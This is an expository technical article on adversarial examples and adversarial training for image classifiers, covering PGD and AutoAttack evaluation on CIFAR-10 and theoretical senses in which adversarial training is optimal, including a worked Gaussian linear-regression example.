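# How close adversarial training comes to optimal robustness, in theory and on CIFAR-10

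## Adversarial examples, robust accuracy and adversarial training

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier return a wrong label. The alteration is usually too small for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported the effect in deep neural networks. They searched for the change that most increased a network's prediction error and found that a barely perceptible one was enough to change the label. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data.

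Adversarial training, the standard defence, fits the classifier to the most damaging altered version of each training image instead of the original. Researchers have proved that, for some simple mathematical models, this method achieves the best possible balance between accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy under attack. On photographs, it leaves many images open to attack, even in CIFAR-10, a small and much-studied dataset. Both findings depend on what the attacker may do and how researchers measure success.

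### The perturbation budget on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, lists its ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. There are 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, with 1,000 test images in each class. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so it consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255.

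The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. On CIFAR-10 researchers usually set it to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest change to any single value. Programs rescale the colour values from 0–255 to 0–1, so the budget is eight steps on the original scale, or about 3% of the range. A colour value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108, and the attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image at once, each in its own direction. Some work instead uses the ℓ2 norm, which is straight-line distance.

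Changes this small can do damage because their effects add up across the inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results into a score. The attacker changes every input by ε in whichever direction moves the score toward the wrong class. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score moves by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, that is about 96m, as much as if 96 typical inputs had gone from their darkest value to their brightest. They tested the attack on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. At ε = 0.25, a quarter of the pixel range, the error rate rose to 99%. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

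The threat model specifies which perturbations are allowed and what the attacker knows. The attacker is usually assumed to be white-box, with full knowledge of the network, including its weights. The perturbation budget must be small enough that the true label stays the same. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half the range can turn any image uniformly grey.

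### Standard accuracy, robust accuracy and adversarial risk

Let f be a classifier and let (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) be test images with their correct labels. Standard accuracy is the share that f labels correctly:

$$\text{standard accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i)=y_i\}$$

The symbol **1** stands for 1 when the condition in braces holds and for 0 when it does not. Robust accuracy sets a harder condition, since the label has to stay correct under every perturbation δ within the budget:

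$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for all }\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\}$$

Robust accuracy can be far lower than standard accuracy but never higher, because leaving the image unchanged also counts as a perturbation within the budget. The public leaderboard RobustBench includes one ordinarily trained network for comparison, which has a standard accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%.

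Theory and training both need a more general quantity. A loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as a model with parameters θ does worse on the input x with label y. Adversarial risk is the worst loss within the budget, averaged over the distribution D from which the data come:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

With ε = 0, adversarial risk becomes the standard risk. If the loss L is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct label, adversarial risk equals robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy. Work on linear regression, where the model predicts a number, uses the squared error. Neural-network classifiers mostly train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, because a count of mistakes has no useful gradient.

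### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The forerunner is a one-step method from Goodfellow and colleagues. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, kept only its sign, and moved every input by the full budget in that direction:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\cdot\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" introduced the fast gradient sign method, which shifts each pixel of an image by a small, fixed amount in the direction that increases the network's loss. Its adversarial training gave equal weight to the loss on the original image and the loss on the altered one. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this training reduced a network's error rate against the attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

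Mądry and colleagues gave the method its present form by stating what a robust model should achieve before choosing any attack. The aim is to find the parameters with the lowest adversarial risk:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the perturbation that raises the current model's loss most, while the trainer solves the outer minimisation. This formulation is appealing because a good solution provides a guarantee. If the worst-case loss on an input is small enough, no perturbation within the budget can make the model misclassify that input, whichever algorithm the attacker uses.

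D is unknown in practice, so the average runs over the training set. For each batch of images, the program searches for a damaging perturbation of each image, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed batch. It has to repeat the search every time, because a perturbation that caused an error with the old parameters may not cause one with the new ones. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that an iteration with the usual ten-step search takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

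Adversarial training can fail when the search for perturbations uses too little compute. When Mądry and his co-authors trained CIFAR-10 networks on one-step perturbations at the 8/255 budget, the networks overfitted to that narrow set of perturbations and showed no robustness against a stronger search.

### Projected gradient descent

The stronger search is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker increases the loss, so "ascent" would be more accurate, but "descent" is the standard term. PGD works as follows.

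1. Start from a random perturbation δ⁰ within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the perturbed input, and move every entry of the perturbation by a fixed step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget. For the ℓ∞ norm this means cutting any entry above ε down to ε, and raising any entry below −ε to −ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

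Steps 2 and 3 together are

$$\delta^{t+1}=\text{proj}_\varepsilon\left(\delta^{t}+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

The attack uses the sign of the gradient because the ℓ∞ norm limits each entry of the perturbation separately, so the attacker can change every entry by the full amount allowed, even where the gradient is small.

A linear classifier with two input features can illustrate the attack. It predicts class +1 when the score s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.4 is positive and class −1 otherwise. The input (0.5, 0.4) belongs to class +1 and has a score of 0.2, so the classifier is correct. Suppose the budget is 0.1, the step size is 0.08 and the random start is δ⁰ = (0.04, −0.02). This start happens to help the classifier by raising the score to 0.30.

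For an input of class +1, the loss rises as the score falls, and the score falls when x₁ decreases and x₂ increases. The sign of the gradient is therefore (−1, +1), and the first step gives δ¹ = (−0.04, 0.06). Both entries are within the budget, so projection changes nothing, and the score is now 0.06. The second step gives (−0.12, 0.14), which projection clips to (−0.1, 0.1). The input is now (0.4, 0.5) and its score is −0.1, so the classifier mislabels it. Any further step ends at the same corner.

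No perturbation within this budget does more harm. The most that an attacker can take off a linear score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ε‖w‖₁, which here is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. A linear classifier with weights w and offset b is thus robust at an input exactly when y(w·x + b) is larger than ε‖w‖₁. For logistic regression, the linear classifier that outputs probabilities, adversarial training then needs no inner search at all. It minimises the average of

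$$\log\left(1+\exp\left(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y(w\cdot x+b)\right)\right)$$

Exact formulas of this kind make linear models a natural place to prove things about adversarial training.

A deep network has no such formula. Its gradient changes from point to point, so PGD may find a harmful perturbation but miss the worst one. The measured accuracy also depends on the number of steps. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against PGD with seven steps of size 2/255. It labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack.

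### How AutoAttack and RobustBench measure robust accuracy

A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated results to poorly chosen step sizes and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network assigns the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of the network's decisions.

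Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two of them use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that begins with large steps and halves the step size when progress stalls. The table gives the accuracy of two CIFAR-10 models under each attack. One is the adversarially trained network of Mądry and his co-authors, and the other is a defence that Pang and colleagues published in 2020.

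| Attack | How it searches | Mądry model | Pang model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unaltered test images | 87.14% | 93.52% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Raises the usual loss | 44.75% | 89.48% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | Aims at nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores | 44.28% | 0.00% |
| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a wrong class | 44.75% | 0.00% |
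| Square Attack | Random search that uses output scores and no gradients | 53.10% | 35.82% |
| All four (AutoAttack) | An image counts as robust only if every attack fails | 44.04% | 0.00% |

With the cross-entropy attack alone, the second model would appear to have a robust accuracy of 89.48%. The attacks give similar figures for the first model, and the combined figure is slightly lower than any single one because the attacks succeed on different images. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, and the difference was more than ten percentage points in 13 cases.

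*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard built on this procedure. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much standard accuracy robust models give up, describes it as the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind. The CIFAR-10 ranking fixes the budget at 8/255 and assumes a white-box attacker. The four attacks run in sequence, each on only the images that withstood the earlier ones. The organisers run the evaluation themselves. They exclude networks that have zero gradients, behave randomly or solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image, since these features tend to obstruct gradient-based attacks without adding much real robustness. If another attack later brings a model's accuracy below its AutoAttack result, the leaderboard also lists the lower figure, under "best known robust accuracy".

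Even with these precautions, the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound. The model is counted as robust on any image where the attack fails, but the attack may have missed a damaging perturbation. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no efficient general method is known. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that a more powerful, undiscovered attack could lower the estimate.

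The error can be large. Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy for one unusual network. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues lowered it to 7.40% by running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one. They later added an automatic warning for models whose accuracy Square Attack lowers noticeably below the level the gradient-based attacks reached. This network was the only model on the leaderboard at the time to trigger the warning.

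Certification methods give a lower bound on true robust accuracy by proving that no perturbation within the budget can change the label. One small network on the RobustBench list has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But its standard accuracy is only 44.73%. For most networks the proven bounds are much looser, which is why the leaderboard ranks models by their accuracy under attack.

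A network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with a variant of adversarial training ranks first in the leaderboard's April 2026 version, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it as number one. Its standard accuracy is 93.68% and its robust accuracy is 73.71%. It mislabels 632 of the 10,000 unmodified test images, and AutoAttack causes it to mislabel another 1,997. In *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) showed that as the data in their model grow relative to the number of parameters, adversarial training's trade-off between standard and adversarial risk approaches the best that any algorithm could achieve with unlimited data and computing power. If the method is optimal in that sense, it is not obvious why its best CIFAR-10 model still fails on more than a quarter of the test images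 under attack.

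## Four meanings of "optimal"

A proof that adversarial training is optimal may concern how well the method minimises its own training objective, how close the trained model comes to the lowest robust error the data allow, how well the method trades standard accuracy against robust accuracy, or how fast its error falls as the training set grows. The method can be optimal in one of these senses but not in another. Each sense is relative to the best achievable result, which can itself be poor.

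### Minimising the training objective

In the narrowest sense, a network's parameters are optimal if no others would give a lower average worst-case loss on the training examples. This does not guarantee robustness on new images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network whose robust test error rose from 43.2% partway through training to 51.4% at the end, while its error on the perturbed training images kept falling.

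Even with unlimited data, a model can have a nearly minimal loss and a high robust error, because the loss is only a substitute for the count of mistakes. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (Li and Telgarsky, 2023) gives a two-point example. The input is −1 or +1, the label is a fair coin toss, and the budget lets the attacker swap one input for the other. The best classifier gives both inputs the same label and has a robust error of 50%. With the logistic loss, the lowest possible adversarial risk is log 2, or 0.693, which a model reaches by scoring both inputs zero. A model that scores +1 at 0.01 and −1 at −0.01 has an adversarial risk of only 0.698, but its robust error is 100%, because the attacker can always move to the input whose score has the wrong sign. Raising the decision threshold from zero to just above 0.01 lowers the robust error to 50%. Li and Telgarsky proved that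 a well-chosen threshold fixes this problem for the logistic loss and many similar ones.

### Reaching the robust Bayes error

A stronger claim is that the trained model reaches the robust Bayes error, the lowest robust error of any classifier on the distribution D:

$$R^*_\varepsilon=\inf_f\ \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[f(x+\delta)\neq y\ \text{ for some }\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\right]$$

If a model reaches this value, more data, a larger network or a different training method cannot lower its robust error at the same budget, although the value may still be high.

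It depends on how close the classes lie to each other. If an input from one class is within 2ε of an input from the other, the attacker can move both to the point halfway between them. The classifier has to give that point a single label, so it gets one of the two wrong. For two equally common classes this leads to the formula

$$R^*_\varepsilon=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-D_\varepsilon\right)$$

D_ε is the smallest possible share of pairs more than 2ε apart when each input of one class is paired with an input of the other. Pydi and Jog (2022) extended the formula to classes of unequal size in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*.

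For example, suppose class A consists of the points 0 and 10 on a line, class B consists of 1 and 20, all four are equally likely, and ε is 1. Without an attack, a classifier can label all four correctly. But an attacker can move both 0 and 1 to 0.5, so any classifier will mislabel at least one of them. The other two points are too far from the opposite class to be confused with it. D_ε is therefore ½, the robust Bayes error is 25%, and a perfect method has a robust accuracy of 75%. As Pydi and Jog note, the robust Bayes error can be zero only if the classes are at least 2ε apart.

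The robust Bayes classifier can differ from the classifier that is best on unaltered inputs. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, mentions the case of two normal distributions with the same variance. Suppose their means are −1 and +1, their standard deviation is 1, and the budget is 2. On unaltered inputs, the best rule splits the line at zero and has a standard accuracy of 84%. Its robust accuracy is only 16%, since an input stays correctly labelled only if it lies more than 2 from the boundary on its own side. A classifier that ignores the input and always answers +1 has a robust accuracy of 50%, the highest possible, so a method that returned it would be optimal by this measure even though the classifier is useless.

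Li and Telgarsky proved that, under idealised conditions, adversarial training can reach the lowest adversarial risk that any function could achieve on any two-class distribution over a bounded set of inputs. Their networks have one hidden layer and use the logistic loss. Training uses the exact worst perturbation at every step and stops while the weights are still close to their random starting values. If the number of hidden units grows as the square root of the number of training examples, and the step size and other settings change at suitable rates, the adversarial risk converges to this minimum. The result concerns the logistic loss, so it carries over to robust error only with a suitable decision threshold.

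### Tracing the Pareto frontier

A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model has a lower standard risk without a higher adversarial risk, or the reverse. Researchers usually trace the frontier by minimising a weighted sum,

$$R(\theta)+\lambda R_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$$

for a range of positive weights λ. The result of Javanmard and colleagues on linear regression is a claim of this kind: with enough data, the models that adversarial training produces approach the frontier.

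A model can be on the frontier and still have low robust accuracy. In the example with two normal distributions, the split at zero has the highest possible standard accuracy, so it is on the frontier despite its 16% robust accuracy. The constant classifier, with 50% on both measures, is also on the frontier. Which of the two is preferable depends on λ. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) shows more generally that if the best classifier for unaltered inputs leaves some of them too close to its boundary, another classifier has a lower weighted sum when λ is large enough.

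For real images the frontier is unknown, and models that appear to lie on it may not. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained two CIFAR-10 networks at the 8/255 budget. The one trained only on perturbed images had a standard accuracy of 79.57% and a robust accuracy of 41.93%. The other, trained on an even mix of perturbed and unaltered images, had 84.72% and 37.56%. Each network beats the other on one measure, as two points on a frontier would. Bartoldson and colleagues' model, with 93.68% and 73.71%, beats both networks on both measures, so neither was on the CIFAR-10 frontier.

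### The best worst-case error rate

Statisticians judge an estimator, a rule that turns n training examples into a classifier, by how it does on the hardest distribution in some family 𝒫. The smallest excess robust error that any estimator can guarantee across the family is

$$\inf_{\hat f_n}\ \sup_{D\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{adv}}(\hat f_n)-R^*_\varepsilon\right]$$

where the adversarial risk counts mistakes. An estimator is minimax optimal if its own worst case matches this value. Most theorems establish the weaker property that the two shrink at the same rate as n grows, which leaves room for a large constant factor. Either way, the guarantee concerns the excess over the robust Bayes error, and the robust Bayes error itself may be large.

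With little data, a minimax-optimal estimator can also have a robust error well above the robust Bayes error. Suppose an input is a single number, −1 or +1. Its sign either agrees with the label 95% of the time or disagrees 95% of the time, and the learner doesn't know which. The attacker's budget is below 1, so the attacker cannot change the sign. With one training example, the best rule is to assume the example is typical. This is correct with probability 0.95, so the expected robust error is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%. No rule can guarantee a lower expected error from one example, but the robust Bayes error is 5%.

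### A distribution in which high accuracy rules out robustness

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution on which they proved that standard and robust accuracy conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

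With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by that amount against the label. The average then has mean −0.03y, and a classifier that relies on it is right about 0.1% of the time. The same budget is far too small to change the sign of x₁, so a classifier that uses only x₁ has standard and robust accuracy of 95%.

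The theorem covers every classifier, including those that combine the two kinds of feature. If the standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the budget is at least 2η, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit on robust accuracy is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 19%. A classifier with 96% standard accuracy can reach at most 76%, and the limit falls to zero as standard accuracy approaches 100%.

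The proof rests on inputs where x₁ points to one label and the weak features point to the other. Without an attack, these conflicts occur in 5% of cases, when x₁ is wrong. Under the attack they occur in 95% of cases, when x₁ is right and the attacker has reversed the weak features. The classifier cannot distinguish the two kinds of conflict. To be right on 99% of unaltered inputs, it can follow x₁ in at most a fifth of the conflicts among them, because x₁ is wrong in each one. It then follows x₁ in at most a fifth of the conflicts under attack too, so it is right in at most a fifth of that 95%, or 19% of cases.

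To make this rigorous, the proof must also cover classifiers that sometimes contradict both kinds of feature. Let a be the probability that the classifier contradicts both when they agree, and b the probability that it follows x₁ when they conflict, each averaged over the two labels. Then

$$\text{standard error}=pa+(1-p)b,\qquad\text{accuracy under the shift}=(1-p)a+pb$$

Since p is at least ½, (1 − p) is no larger than p²/(1 − p). Substituting this gives

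$$(1-p)a+pb\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\left(pa+(1-p)b\right)\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The shift is only one of the attacks the budget allows, so robust accuracy cannot be higher than this.

The result depends on two properties of the construction. First, the weak features have the same spread for both labels and differ only in their mean, so shifting them by 2η turns their distribution for one label exactly into their distribution for the other. Second, x₁ is sometimes wrong, so a classifier needs the weak features to exceed an accuracy of p. If x₁ were always right, accuracy and robustness would not conflict. The number of weak features does not appear in the bound, but it explains why a small perturbation is enough. With more features, each can be less informative and their average will still identify the label, so η can shrink in proportion to 1/√d. More training data would not help, because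 the theorem also covers classifiers built with full knowledge of the distribution.

Adversarial training does as well as possible here. Tsipras and colleagues analysed a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss penalises inputs on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, in the population limit with η at least 4/√d and p at most 0.975. Ordinary training gives a standard accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training gives the weak features zero weight, because the attacker can take away more from each than it contributes on average, so the classifier has standard and robust accuracy p for attack budgets from 2η up to 1.

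No classifier has a higher robust accuracy at those budgets. The attacker can either shift the weak features or do nothing, so robust accuracy is at most the average of the standard accuracy and the accuracy under the shift. From the two expressions above, that average is ½ + (p − ½)(b − a), which is at most p. If p were 0.6, adversarial training would still reach the robust Bayes error, but its robust accuracy would be 60%.

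### A trade-off for general distributions

The construction is artificial, and its exact numbers depend on its symmetry. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, derived a bound that needs no particular distribution. The idea is simplest when the loss counts mistakes. If a classifier gives different labels to an input and to some perturbed version of it, at least one of the labels is wrong. Therefore

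$$R(f)+R_{\text{adv}}(f)\ \ge\ \Pr\left[f\text{ changes its label somewhere within the budget of }X\right]$$

For other losses, Bahmani requires a kind of triangle inequality: if two predictions are far apart, they cannot both have a low loss on the same label. Squared error satisfies this condition, and so does the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals cross-entropy when each training label names a single class. For both of these losses,

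$$R(f)+R_{\text{adv}}(f)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{6}\max\left\{\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|f(X+\Delta)-f(X)\|_1^2\right],\ \mathbb{E}\,\|Y-Y'\|_1^2\right\}$$

The first term in the braces measures how sharply the predictions change near a typical input. The second measures label noise, where Y and Y′ are two independent labels for the same input.

This bound implies a trade-off only for datasets where every predictor with nearly the lowest standard risk changes sharply within the budget. When the classes are well separated, a classifier can be accurate and also constant around each input, so the bound allows both risks to be low. In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, the bound correctly implies that the classifier based on the average of the weak features has a robust error near 100%. Deriving the 19% limit from the bound would also require showing that every classifier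 with 99% standard accuracy changes its label near most inputs.

Bahmani worked out the condition for linear regression, where the label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise with standard deviation σ. With uncorrelated features of variance 1 and an ℓ2 attack budget ε, no predictor can keep both risks close to the noise level if ε is much larger than σ divided by the length of the true weight vector. The exception is when the noise is so large that even the best predictor is poor. For an ℓ∞ budget, with the same features and a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, the result guarantees no robustness beyond a budget of order 1/√d, the same dependence on dimension as in the construction of Tsipras and colleagues. Both thresholds leave out constant factors, so neither gives a usable figure for CIFAR-10.

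### When a robust Bayes classifier exists

The robust Bayes error is an infimum, so classifiers can get arbitrarily close to it, but there may be no classifier that attains it. Without an attacker, the classifier that picks the more probable label at each input attains the minimum error. Under attack, the loss at one input depends on the labels the classifier assigns to all the inputs around it, so nobody can build the best classifier one input at a time.

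Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) proved in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* that a robust Bayes classifier exists for two classes if the inputs are vectors of real numbers, the budget is a closed ball in any norm, and at least one class has a probability density. The extended version corrects their original conference paper, which omitted the density condition.

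1. Take a sequence of classifiers whose robust errors approach the infimum. Describe each one by the region of inputs that it labels +1.
2. Expand each region by ε, which gives the set of inputs that the attacker can move into it. Choose a subsequence for which these expanded regions settle down, except on a set of zero volume.
3. Show that the limit of the original regions has a robust error no higher than the infimum, so the limit is a robust Bayes classifier.

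The second step is the hard one, and it uses the density condition. Expanded regions are unions of balls of radius ε, so their boundaries have zero volume, and a class with a density has zero probability there.

Pydi and Jog did not need to assume a density. They treated the problem as a game in which one player chooses the region to label +1 and the other, the attacker, chooses how to perturb the two class distributions. For vectors of real numbers, they proved that both players have a best choice and that it makes no difference who moves first. In more general spaces, their theorems guarantee only regions that come arbitrarily close to the optimum.

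Other work extends these results towards neural networks. In *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) proved that minimisers also exist for a broad class of surrogate losses. *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (2023) covers more than two classes, under conditions on the penalty the attacker incurs for each perturbation.

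There may be several robust Bayes classifiers. In *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) explains that for two equally common classes with normal distributions of the same variance, the optimum is essentially unique only while ε is less than half the distance between the means. For larger ε, labelling every input +1 and labelling every input −1 are equally good.

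## A proof of the best possible trade-off in Gaussian linear regression

Javanmard and colleagues proved their optimality result for one kind of linear regression. In that setting, they could calculate the Pareto frontier between standard and adversarial risk exactly and compare adversarially trained models with it.

### The data, the learner and the attacker

In linear regression the label is a number, and the model predicts it with a weighted sum of the features. Each input x has p features, which are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is

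$$y=x\cdot\theta_0+w,\qquad w\sim N(0,\sigma_0^2)$$

where θ₀ is the true parameter vector and w is noise. The learner sees n such pairs but not θ₀, and fits a vector θ that predicts x·θ. The loss is the squared error. The attacker may add any perturbation Δ to the input as long as its ℓ2 length is at most ε, and cannot change the label.

The theory describes large problems, in which n and p grow together while n/p approaches a constant δ. The signal and the noise also grow with p, so that ‖θ₀‖²/p approaches a constant V² and σ₀²/p approaches a constant σ². Both risks are divided by p to keep them finite.

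Even a small perturbation can do harm in this setting. With p = 1,000, a typical input has length √1000, or about 32, so a perturbation of length 0.5 is less than 2% of the input's length. But θ₀ has a length of about 32V, so the attacker can shift its prediction by up to 0.5 × 32V = 16V. The noise has a standard deviation of 32σ, so if σ and V are equal, the attacker can increase the size of every error by half the noise's standard deviation.

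### A closed form for the inner maximisation

On a perturbed input, the model's error is (y − x·θ) − Δ·θ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Δ·θ always lies between −ε‖θ‖ and ε‖θ‖. The attacker picks whichever end makes the existing error larger, so

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon}\left(y-(x+\Delta)\cdot\theta\right)^2=\left(|y-x\cdot\theta|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|\right)^2$$

The worst perturbation is −ε·sign(y − x·θ)·θ/‖θ‖. It lies along the same line for every example, and only its sign varies. As with logistic regression, adversarial training therefore needs no search for perturbations. Expanding the square and averaging over the training set gives the function that it minimises:

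$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-x_i\cdot\theta)^2+2\varepsilon\|\theta\|\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|y_i-x_i\cdot\theta|+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term is the ordinary least-squares loss, and the other two penalise long parameter vectors. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, similarly adds a fixed multiple of ‖θ‖² to the least-squares loss.

In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) studied this similarity for other attack norms. The closed form stays the same except that the dual norm replaces ‖θ‖. For an ℓ∞ attacker, the dual norm is ‖θ‖₁, the sum of absolute weights that also appeared in the formula for linear classifiers. On data from 442 diabetes patients, they found that ℓ∞ adversarial training gave almost the same coefficients as the lasso, which penalises ‖θ‖₁.

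### Formulas for the two risks

On a new test point, the error y − x·θ equals w + x·(θ₀ − θ). This has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ₀² + ‖θ − θ₀‖². Dividing by p gives the standard risk, which in the limit is

$$\text{SR}(\theta)=\sigma^2+\frac{1}{p}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

The adversarial risk is the average of (|y − x·θ| + ε‖θ‖)², again divided by p. The absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 averages √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Hence

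$$\text{AR}(\theta)=\text{SR}(\theta)+\varepsilon^2\,\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{p}+2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\,\frac{\|\theta\|}{\sqrt{p}}\,\sqrt{\text{SR}(\theta)}$$

The standard risk is lowest at θ₀. The two additional terms grow with the length of θ, so a somewhat shorter vector may have a lower adversarial risk.

### The Pareto frontier

Both risks are convex functions of θ, so minimising λ·SR + AR for different weights λ traces the frontier. Here the weight is on the standard risk, and λ = 0 gives the model with the lowest adversarial risk. Among all vectors of a given length, the one that points in the direction of θ₀ has the lowest standard risk, and therefore the lowest adversarial risk too. Every model on the frontier is thus a shrunken copy of the true parameter, cθ₀, with c between 0 and 1. Javanmard and colleagues write c as 1/(1 + γ), where γ solves the pair of equations

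$$\gamma=\frac{\varepsilon^2+\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\varepsilon A}{1+\lambda+\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\varepsilon/A},\qquad A=\frac{1}{V}\sqrt{(1+\gamma)^2\sigma^2+\gamma^2V^2}$$

and ε is the budget at test time.

Take σ = V = 1 and a test budget of 0.5. For θ = cθ₀ the formulas become

$$\text{SR}=1+(1-c)^2,\qquad \text{AR}=\text{SR}+0.25\,c^2+0.798\,c\,\sqrt{\text{SR}}$$

The true parameter (c = 1) has a standard risk of 1 and an adversarial risk of 1 + 0.25 + 0.798, or about 2.05. The equations with λ = 0 give γ = 0.933, so the adversarial risk is lowest at c = 0.517. The table shows this model and several others.

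| Model | Standard risk | Adversarial risk | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True parameter, c = 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 | Yes, the end with the lowest standard risk |
| c = 0.74 | 1.07 | 1.81 | Yes, λ = 1 |
| c = 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 | Yes, λ = 0 |
| c = 0.25 | 1.56 | 1.83 | No |
| Always predict zero, c = 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | No |

The first part of the shrinkage gives the better trade-off. Going from c = 1 to c = 0.74 lowers the adversarial risk by 0.23 and raises the standard risk by only 0.07. Going on to c = 0.52 lowers the adversarial risk by only about another 0.06 and raises the standard risk by 0.17. Under attack, the true parameter does slightly worse than a model that always predicts zero.

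At larger budgets, predicting zero becomes the best defence. Setting the slope of the adversarial risk at c = 0 to zero shows that this happens once the budget reaches

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,\frac{V}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+V^2}}$$

which is 0.89 when σ = V = 1. Ribeiro and colleagues proved the corresponding result for a finite training set and any attack norm. With an ℓ2 attacker, adversarial training returns the zero vector exactly when the budget is at least ‖Xᵀy‖₂/‖y‖₁, where X is the matrix of training inputs and y the vector of labels. For the Gaussian data here, this ratio approaches the same threshold as n/p grows.

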